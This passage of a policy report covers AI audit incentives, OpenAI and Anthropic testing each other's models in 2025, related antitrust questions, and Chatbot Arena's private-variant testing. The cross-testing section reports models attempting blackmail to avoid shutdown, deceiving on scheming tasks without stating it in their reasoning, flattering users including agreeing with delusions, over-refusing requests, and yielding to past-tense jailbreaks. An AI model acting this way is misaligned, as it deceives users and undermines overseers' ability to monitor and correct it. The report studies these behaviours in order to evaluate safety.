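Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit an environmental audit every year. In the group the researchers studied, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

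The regulator, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system did not produce reliable information. Some said a plant could buy a report for about $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly placed half the plants in each region under new rules:

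1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors knew that their pay would depend on their accuracy in these checks.

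Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues still found the difference when they compared each auditor's reports under one set with those under the other, so a few dishonest firms cannot alone explain the old results.

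The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

All four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the effect. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

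### What carries over to AI

The Illinois system resembles Gujarat's old one in the most important respect, since the company chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's three-year limit, although that limit did not prevent false reports. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that banning result-dependent fees will be enough.

The spot-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team can also rerun an automated AI test on the same version of a model, which would expose an auditor who invented or misreported a score. But much of an AI audit depends on judgement. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, she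 would have a reason to guess what the other team would conclude.

Frontier AI also has very few developers and few people qualified to audit them. The researchers had enough readings from hundreds of plants to detect a pattern of false reports, but an AI auditor with two clients might produce only two reports a year. Random assignment could send Alder a team that had just left Birch. Each spot-check would also expose the company's secrets to another group of outsiders.

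Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke pollution limits. The plants seem to have cut pollution because they expected accurate reports to have consequences. Accurate reports might change AI developers' behavior less in Illinois, where the attorney general can only sue for a modest penalty.

### Other ways to pay

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy that developers would pay into a common fund, on a sliding scale based on the expected work. An administrator that neither developers nor verifiers helped to govern would choose a verifier for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages. Verifiers would compete by submitting testing plans, and the administrator would consider price only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object to a verifier because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose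 the replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original verifier could block.

This would remove the developer's control over both the choice of auditor and the payment, as the Gujarat experiment did. However, it requires legislation and several institutions that do not exist yet. It could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a committee that spent a month comparing bids would use up half the time between releases.

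There is stronger precedent for the levy than for assigning auditors. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their trials. Both fees go to an overseer, but public companies still hire their own accountants. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

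Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm, appoint the reviewer itself, and make the firm pay. An AI regulator could do the same, which would be simpler than setting up a fund. It would need staff who could tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and it would have to resist political pressure over whom to appoint. The developer would have to admit a team it had not chosen, which would make security checks on the team more important.

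Mandatory rotation, which requires developers to change auditors periodically, would need the least new administration. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported it for company auditors around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but the reforms did not include it. Limiting the number of consecutive years an auditor can work for a developer reduces the auditor's incentive to be lenient in the hope of repeat business, though one who wants the developer's recommendation to its next client still has a reason to be. If there are few qualified auditors, a strict limit could soon leave a developer with none.

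Developers could also endow a trust to pay evaluators without waiting for a law. Meta set up an irrevocable trust of $130 million to fund the board that reviews its decisions on removing content. The money was meant to last six years, and the board depends on Meta for more. AI evaluators funded this way could criticise their funders freely at first, but perhaps less so as the money ran out.

### Capture and false assurance

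A licensing scheme can fail if the industry gains influence over the people who set its criteria. In California, the working groups that advise on criteria for verifiers must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competition should keep any one company from writing criteria that favour its own methods. It protects less well against criteria that are too easy for everyone, which all the companies might prefer.

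Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says in a statement reposted by Webull that verifiers should compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Competition may well improve verifiers' methods, but if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers also compete to please them, as the credit rating agencies did with their clients.

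Revocation works best for frequent harms. Connecticut can remove a verifier if a model it approved causes the harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. If models often leaked personal data, the state would soon see which verifiers had missed the problem. But a verifier that was careless in checking for a catastrophe that may never happen could keep a perfect record for years. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and hold auditors accountable for poor work. It could check audits without waiting for a disaster, but its staff would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors.

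The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that the audits Illinois requires have no standard method, no credentialed auditors and no agreed standards of evidence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Its members have an interest in avoiding audits, but Kalkar and colleagues, who support independent verification, agree that no institutions exist to certify AI evaluators. They propose first checking verifiers' expertise and quality controls, licensing each verifier only for particular kinds of work, and adding requirements as better methods appear. Verifiers would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question.

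Illinois's narrow audit is easier to defend on this point. Auditors can check whether Alder ran the tests it promised mostly through records and interviews, which they already know how to handle. Nobody can yet reliably answer the scientific question of whether those tests can rule out a catastrophe, but customers may mistake a passed audit for evidence that the tests can do so.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. At Level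 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

None of the three state laws requires a verifier to state such a level. An Illinois audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. An expert could probably estimate the level from that, unless the developer had redacted too much, but a hospital or bank reading only the summary might not know to ask about it.

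## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

Many qualified testers work for AI developers. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had some of their own testers run the company's internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August and called the exercise the first of its kind. Anthropic published its results on its *Alignment Science Blog* the same month.

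### What each company tested

The companies gave each other access through an API, the interface that lets outside programs use a model. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but left in place the models' training to refuse dangerous requests. Neither company let the other test an unreleased model.

| | OpenAI as tester | Anthropic as tester |
|---|---|---|
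| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Subjects | Obeying instructions in the right order of priority, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, sabotage |
| Scale | For example, 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each, and 13 scheming tasks run 100 times each | Thousands of simulated conversations, and 50 open-ended audits of each model |
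| Scoring | Largely automated, with staff checking many of the apparent failures | Largely by Claude models |

OpenAI found the Claude models very good at keeping to their instructions. It hid a password in the instructions and tried to trick each model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers. Putting the question in the past tense often worked on the Claude models. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader, which had marked some tactful refusals as failures.

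The models differed most clearly in how they handled uncertainty. On factual questions, without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more up. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models on the scheming tasks, which tempted models to lie, cheat or sabotage their work. However, o3 usually stated in its written reasoning that it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without stating this, which would make it harder to monitor.

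Anthropic's main findings appear in an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after only a direct request. All the models sometimes flattered users, even agreeing with delusions, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong enough reason. o3 was better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures, but it wrongly refused about 4 per cent of requests in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

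Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about large-scale sabotage or loss of control with any of the models. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery with every model except o3.

### Why the results do not rank the companies

Both companies warned against direct comparisons, and the way OpenAI developed its tests supports that warning. OpenAI had built many of them to break its own models. Human testers had found conversations that made particular models disobey, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. It had developed almost all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models. Claude may therefore have done well partly because the tests weren't designed to find its particular weaknesses.

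Other features of the tests favoured the tester's own models. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's advice on how to use its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests also required the tester to write the start of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. Claude did much of the scoring for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

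OpenAI's attempt to make the comparison fair could distort the results. Its models accept a separate "developer message" that sets rules for a product, but Claude has no close equivalent, so OpenAI left it out. In one test, a model acting as a maths tutor had to avoid giving students the answer. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75. The published comparison used lower scores than OpenAI's models could achieve in a real product.

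Nobody has measured how far these biases cancel out, but they matter less when a test finds an individual fault. If GPT-4.1 explains how to make a dangerous drug, that is a problem regardless of how Claude would have scored on the same test. OpenAI suggested that standard testing software would make such exercises easier and that the American and British government institutes could help.

The findings were also soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before either report came out, and responded to several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model. Those improvements may be real, but the evidence for them came from OpenAI, because the exercise did not include a retest by Anthropic.

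### A competitor's motives

A rival is an unusually capable tester because it has seen similar models fail and has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. It may also think of tests that the developer has not considered. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which were outside OpenAI's usual priorities.

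There is little sign that either company exaggerated what it found in 2025, though this is an obvious risk when rivals test each other's models. Anthropic ranked an OpenAI model above its own flagship, and OpenAI attributed most of Claude's apparent weakness against jailbreaks to errors by its own grader. Each company knew that the other was about to publish too, so an unfair report would have risked retaliation.

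But the same threat can make both companies too lenient. Suppose Alder finds an embarrassing fault in Birch's model a week before both reports are due. Alder may describe it mildly in the hope that Birch will do the same. Readers of two mild reports could not tell whether the companies had been fair or had gone easy on each other. Companies that review each other's entries to shared benchmarks face a similar temptation. Anthropic released its evaluation materials, which helps because outsiders can repeat the tests without either company's cooperation.

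A tester can also use what it learns to compete. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) points to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The 2025 exercise added little to this risk, since any customer could already collect answers from the released models. The risk would be much greater with an unreleased model or a long period of privileged access.

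Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products with Claude, by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

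Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding and writing as well as on safety. The exception is hard to apply because an engineer might ask Claude the same coding questions to measure its abilities, look for hidden sabotage or work out how to beat it.

The joint publication went ahead four weeks after the dispute. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated and that such collaboration was increasingly important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Still, Anthropic had shown that one competitor can easily withdraw another's access.

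### The second agreement

No second exercise between the two companies is publicly known, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to one in 2026. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding contract, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API for vulnerabilities and dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data. The terms again excluded unreleased models.

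Ehsan relays a report that the talks reached the contract stage and then ended "for unknown reasons". He suggests that a company's lawyers would see an immediate disadvantage in showing a competitor where its model fails, while the safety benefit is spread across society. He also cites Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar and argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned against it. Musk saw this liability as the reason the warnings would work, but it also gives companies a reason not to sign an agreement under which they would receive them.

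Liability alone probably doesn't explain the failure. A warning from AISI or METR also leaves a written record, yet both companies continue to work with those testers. The proposed agreement covered only models already on sale, so a warning would have come too late to stop a model's first release, but it could still have embarrassed a company that left the fault in place or repeated it in the next version.

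Ehsan thinks such testing would have to be compulsory to last, because a company that volunteers creates a record of its faults that competitors can avoid by staying out. Requiring every company to take part would remove that disadvantage, but large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. He also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep out competitors without making anyone much safer.

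### Sharing results and agreeing on dates

Any such arrangement must also comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are most hostile to agreements that fix prices or restrict supply. They usually judge exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

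Suppose Alder discovers that questions phrased in the past tense get around Birch's safeguards, and tells Birch. Birch fixes the problem and releases its next model whenever it likes. Customers get a safer product, and the two companies still compete. If Alder and Birch instead agree that neither will release a new model before September, customers lose some of the benefits of competition. The companies may have an excellent safety reason, but they have jointly made a decision about supply that each would normally make alone.

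Test results can fall between these two cases. If Birch tests Alder's unreleased model, it learns roughly when the model will be released and how good it is. If the model is disappointing, Birch might delay its own without either company promising anything. Testing only released models, as in 2025, avoids most of this problem, as does using an independent tester that keeps each company's secrets.

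### The subscribers' lawsuit

The legal risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They argue that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026), and they want a court order and triple damages. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

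The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked documents. Dario Amodei had written that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes that work as steps to address safety issues.

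The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, which is the weak point in their argument. Companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and executives can publicly favour a slowdown without promising each other anything.

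The suit does not rely on the mutual testing of 2025, but it could discourage further testing of this kind. If a request for legal permission can be used as evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer may advise against making one. A meeting between two companies' safety teams may also seem riskier when a plaintiff can cite it as part of a wider pact.

Amodei's waiver is one way to reduce that risk. Guidance from regulators is another. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Regulators could issue similar guidance for AI, approving exchanges of jailbreaks and test methods but warning against discussion of release dates, and the companies would remain liable if they went further. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so consumers could still sue. A waiver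 passed by Congress could give the companies more protection, but if drafted too broadly, it might also cover an agreement to keep a better product off the market.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The industry already has an information-sharing agreement that doesn't require companies to test each other's models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had signed it. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempted misuse, and worrying new capabilities. If Alder finds a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models too, it can warn them without handing over its own model or discussing when it will release its next one.

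The Forum's agreement is easier to sustain than mutual testing because each member decides what to reveal. It also works for more than two companies. But the other members learn only what a company has found and is willing to admit, and they don't get to look for faults it missed. The agreement can spread a known warning quickly, but the public may learn nothing. Unlike the 2025 exercise, it gives outsiders no second opinion on a developer's claims.

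Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could remove some of the mismatches that undermined the 2025 comparison. They could also raise the antitrust problem again, particularly if three of the largest developers wrote rules that smaller competitors had to meet, or agreed on conditions for releasing a model.

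## Chatbot Arena and private testing before publication

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each company chose the questions and arranged the marking. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors ask the questions and judge the answers. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities launched it in 2023, and it became the best-known ranking of language models. Developers cannot see the questions in advance, because visitors make them up as they go. But a developer can privately test many versions of a model on the site before releasing one, which can raise the published score.

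### From votes to scores

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question and gets answers from two models that the site has picked. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, or mark both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name doesn't influence it, but visitors can still choose an answer because it is charming rather than correct.

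The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It assumes that each competitor has one fixed strength, and finds the strengths that best explain the results. If two models have scores A and B on the Arena's scale, the chance that the first beats the second is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a comparison. A 100-point lead raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91 per cent.

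Suppose Alder's model beats an older model in 200 of 300 votes, or odds of 2 to 1, and the older model beats Birch's in 180 of 300, or 3 to 2. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so Alder's model should beat Birch's at odds of 3 to 1, even though no visitor has compared the two. Alder's score would be about 190 points higher than Birch's.

The gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time. By the formula above, that is a gap of about 56 points, so an error of 20 points could move a model several places.

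### The Llama 4 mismatch

In spring 2025 Meta entered the model "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Chatbot Arena. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed this was the Llama 4 model they could download. Once they had the public version, they noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had appeared on the Arena.

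Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, but the site's operator, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect", it wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version of the model to the site, and promised to change its rules.

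Under the current rules, a developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it has tested the released version. A developer can still make a model that pleases Arena voters, as long as it releases that same model.

### The private variants

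Three weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had been testing many other versions too. They studied two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena's public data left out private tests, so to find them the researchers wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025, collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves.

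On the main leaderboard, 27 private models gave responses that identified them as Meta's. Another 16 appeared on the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Singh and colleagues attributed ten private models to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from universities.

A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four answers or fewer. The count of 27 is therefore uncertain, but the operator did not dispute it in its published reply. Cohere Labs did correct the figures for Google's private tests after publication, according to The Logic.

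Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models. They disclosed this. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but much of their evidence comes from data anyone can download.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

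If Alder submits N equally good variants, their scores will still differ, because each depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. If these random errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest score will on average exceed the variants' true score by s times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested (N) | Expected maximum | Apparent gain if s = 10 points |
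|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

With 27 variants, Alder can expect to gain about 20 points without improving anything. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so even a strict limit on private tests would leave some of it.

Ten points is a realistic error for a short test. Singh and colleagues calculate that for evenly matched models, the error s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,000. At 3,000 votes, the gain from 27 variants would be about 13 points. They estimate somewhat larger gains because they replace the expected maximum with a simpler upper limit, √(2 ln N), which for 27 variants is 2.57 instead of 2.00.

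They also tried this on the real site by submitting two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The Arena can correct this bias by testing the winning variant again. Alder chose the variant partly because chance had raised its score with one set of voters, and there is no reason to expect the same with new voters. If the Arena discards the old votes and uses only new ones, the expected error is zero. If it pools them, the bias shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. For example, a 20-point bias from 1,200 votes falls to about 5 points after 3,600 new ones.

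Retesting does not remove real differences between variants. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the best-scoring of 50 will score about 47 points above the average. About 4 of those points are luck. The other 43 are a real advantage with Arena voters and will remain when new votes are collected. Birch may have had an equally popular variant, but if it submitted only one, it had to guess which one voters would prefer.

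Limits on submissions are an old defence against this kind of selection. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, let each team submit results to its test server at most twice a week. In June 2015 its organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. They barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised. ImageNet's test pictures were fixed, so each extra score also gave the team information about the test itself, and there was no stream of new pictures on which to check the winner. Unlike ImageNet, the Arena set no limit on how many variants Meta could test.

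### Unequal data and removals

Private tests also give a developer data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena receives every question that visitors put to that model, so testing more variants brings it more questions. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three. Developers whose models ran on someone else's computers could see only public data or request a 20 per cent sample.

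Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download under various restrictions, together received 29.7 per cent, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent. The shares are uneven partly because the site shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days in the sample, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34 per cent of comparisons, while Reka, a small developer, never exceeded 3.3 per cent. These peaks are rough estimates because the daily samples contained only 100 to 200 comparisons.

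The Arena had also stopped showing most older models. It officially listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from comparisons in March and April 2025. It had removed 89 per cent of open-source models in this way, 88 per cent of open-weight ones and 80 per cent of proprietary ones. That difference is fairly small, and the lack of notice seems the stronger complaint.

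Removing models from the Arena can make scores less reliable because the mix of questions changes over time. English fell from over 80 per cent of questions in April 2023 to nearly 50 per cent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early would keep a score based mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues removed one halfway through while the type of task was changing, and the final ranking of the models changed.

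To find out whether Arena data helps a developer, researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from the Arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
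|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the models did not get better at general knowledge. Visitors also repeat questions, which helps explain why old ones are useful. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers, promised several changes and disputed many of the claims.

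LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8 per cent for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent. The paper counted open-weight models separately, and adding them to its open-source figure gives 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's number. By either total, proprietary models got about 60 per cent of the data.

The paper had claimed that private testing could add 100 points to a model's score. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had simply chosen how much the variants differed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For identical variants, the calculation above gives 14 points and the paper's approximation gives 18, so the estimates of the gain from luck alone are close. The paper's main text now puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 differing variants, although one of its summaries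 still gives 100 points for ten. LMArena is right that such numbers depend on the assumed spread between variants. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can check the real spread among the 27 variants, because their scores are private.

The operator's *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that real differences between variants are not a problem, since part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers choose the best model. The statistics cannot settle this part of the dispute. The argument is reasonable if Arena voters resemble the people who will use the model, but less convincing if a developer ends up choosing the variant that uses the most emojis.

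The leaderboard placed two identical copies of Aya several ranks apart. LMArena correctly pointed out that their scores had overlapping margins of error, so the scores were no evidence of a real difference. This does not answer the criticism, because a developer that picks its highest score is exploiting random differences.

**Equal treatment.** LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. The policy, published by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, allowed developers to test models anonymously and receive the results privately. But it did not mention testing several variants at once, and LMArena promised to state in future that this was allowed. Smaller developers may well not have known that they could ask. LMArena also counted nine private tests for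 Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere had run none on the main leaderboard before the researchers' experiment, so the count does not show that it already knew about the practice. None of this proves that LMArena intended to favour anyone, since it may have just agreed to whatever the large developers requested.

**Training on Arena data.** LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlate closely with the Arena's rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, so the experiment shows a clear benefit on Arena-style questions, but not that a model's win rate among Arena voters would double.

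LMArena did not dispute the number of removed models and promised to mark retired models publicly. It defended showing the best models more often, saying this gives visitors a better experience.

The reply was weakest on selective publication. In an earlier response on social media, LMArena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that a developer could still submit dozens of models, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. The public also doesn't learn how many attempts a developer made, and a developer that needs 27 attempts to reach second place may be less skilled than one that needs two.

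### The current rules

Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations, but not the two that would restrict private testing most. Its current rules are in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | The developer gets private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, with no limit except the site's capacity |
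| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | The site keeps a public list of models retired from comparisons |

Retesting is now the main protection against lucky scores. In 2025 LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model that a developer tested anonymously and then released. Its score stays "preliminary" until the Arena has enough fresh votes, but the rule does not specify how many are enough or whether the old votes still count afterwards. If they do, some of the bias remains. Headlines about a new model may also appear long before its score is corrected.

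It may have become harder for outsiders to check the leaderboard. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public rankings so that anyone could reproduce them. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction" of the data, and the current rules also promise only a fraction.

Hays and colleagues examined a related tactic, in which a developer publicly enters several copies of one model. They proved that this can raise the developer's chance of coming first, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because each copy has its own chance of ranking at the top.

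Under one proposal, each developer would rank its own models before the votes come in. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer called Alder enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 gets 1,195 points and copy 2 gets 1,210, both receive 1,195. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps the 1,210 it would have had anyway, so the second copy gains Alder almost nothing. But the scheme assumes that every submitted model is public, so it would not stop a developer from choosing among private variants.

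Private testing is a large part of the site's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

### Who owns the Arena and who pays it

In 2024 LMSYS wrote that the Arena was funded only by gifts with no conditions attached. The donors already included companies with an interest in the rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, thanks Google, Microsoft and the investment firm a16z for their support.

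The project became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute. It raised $100 million within weeks, according to 新智元's *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026), a Chinese report on the business. In September 2025 it began selling model developers and other businesses a service called AI Evaluations, which analyzes in detail how a model performs with the site's visitors, including where it fails. It still ranks public models for free.

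By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the investment. Both had earlier invested in developers that the Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

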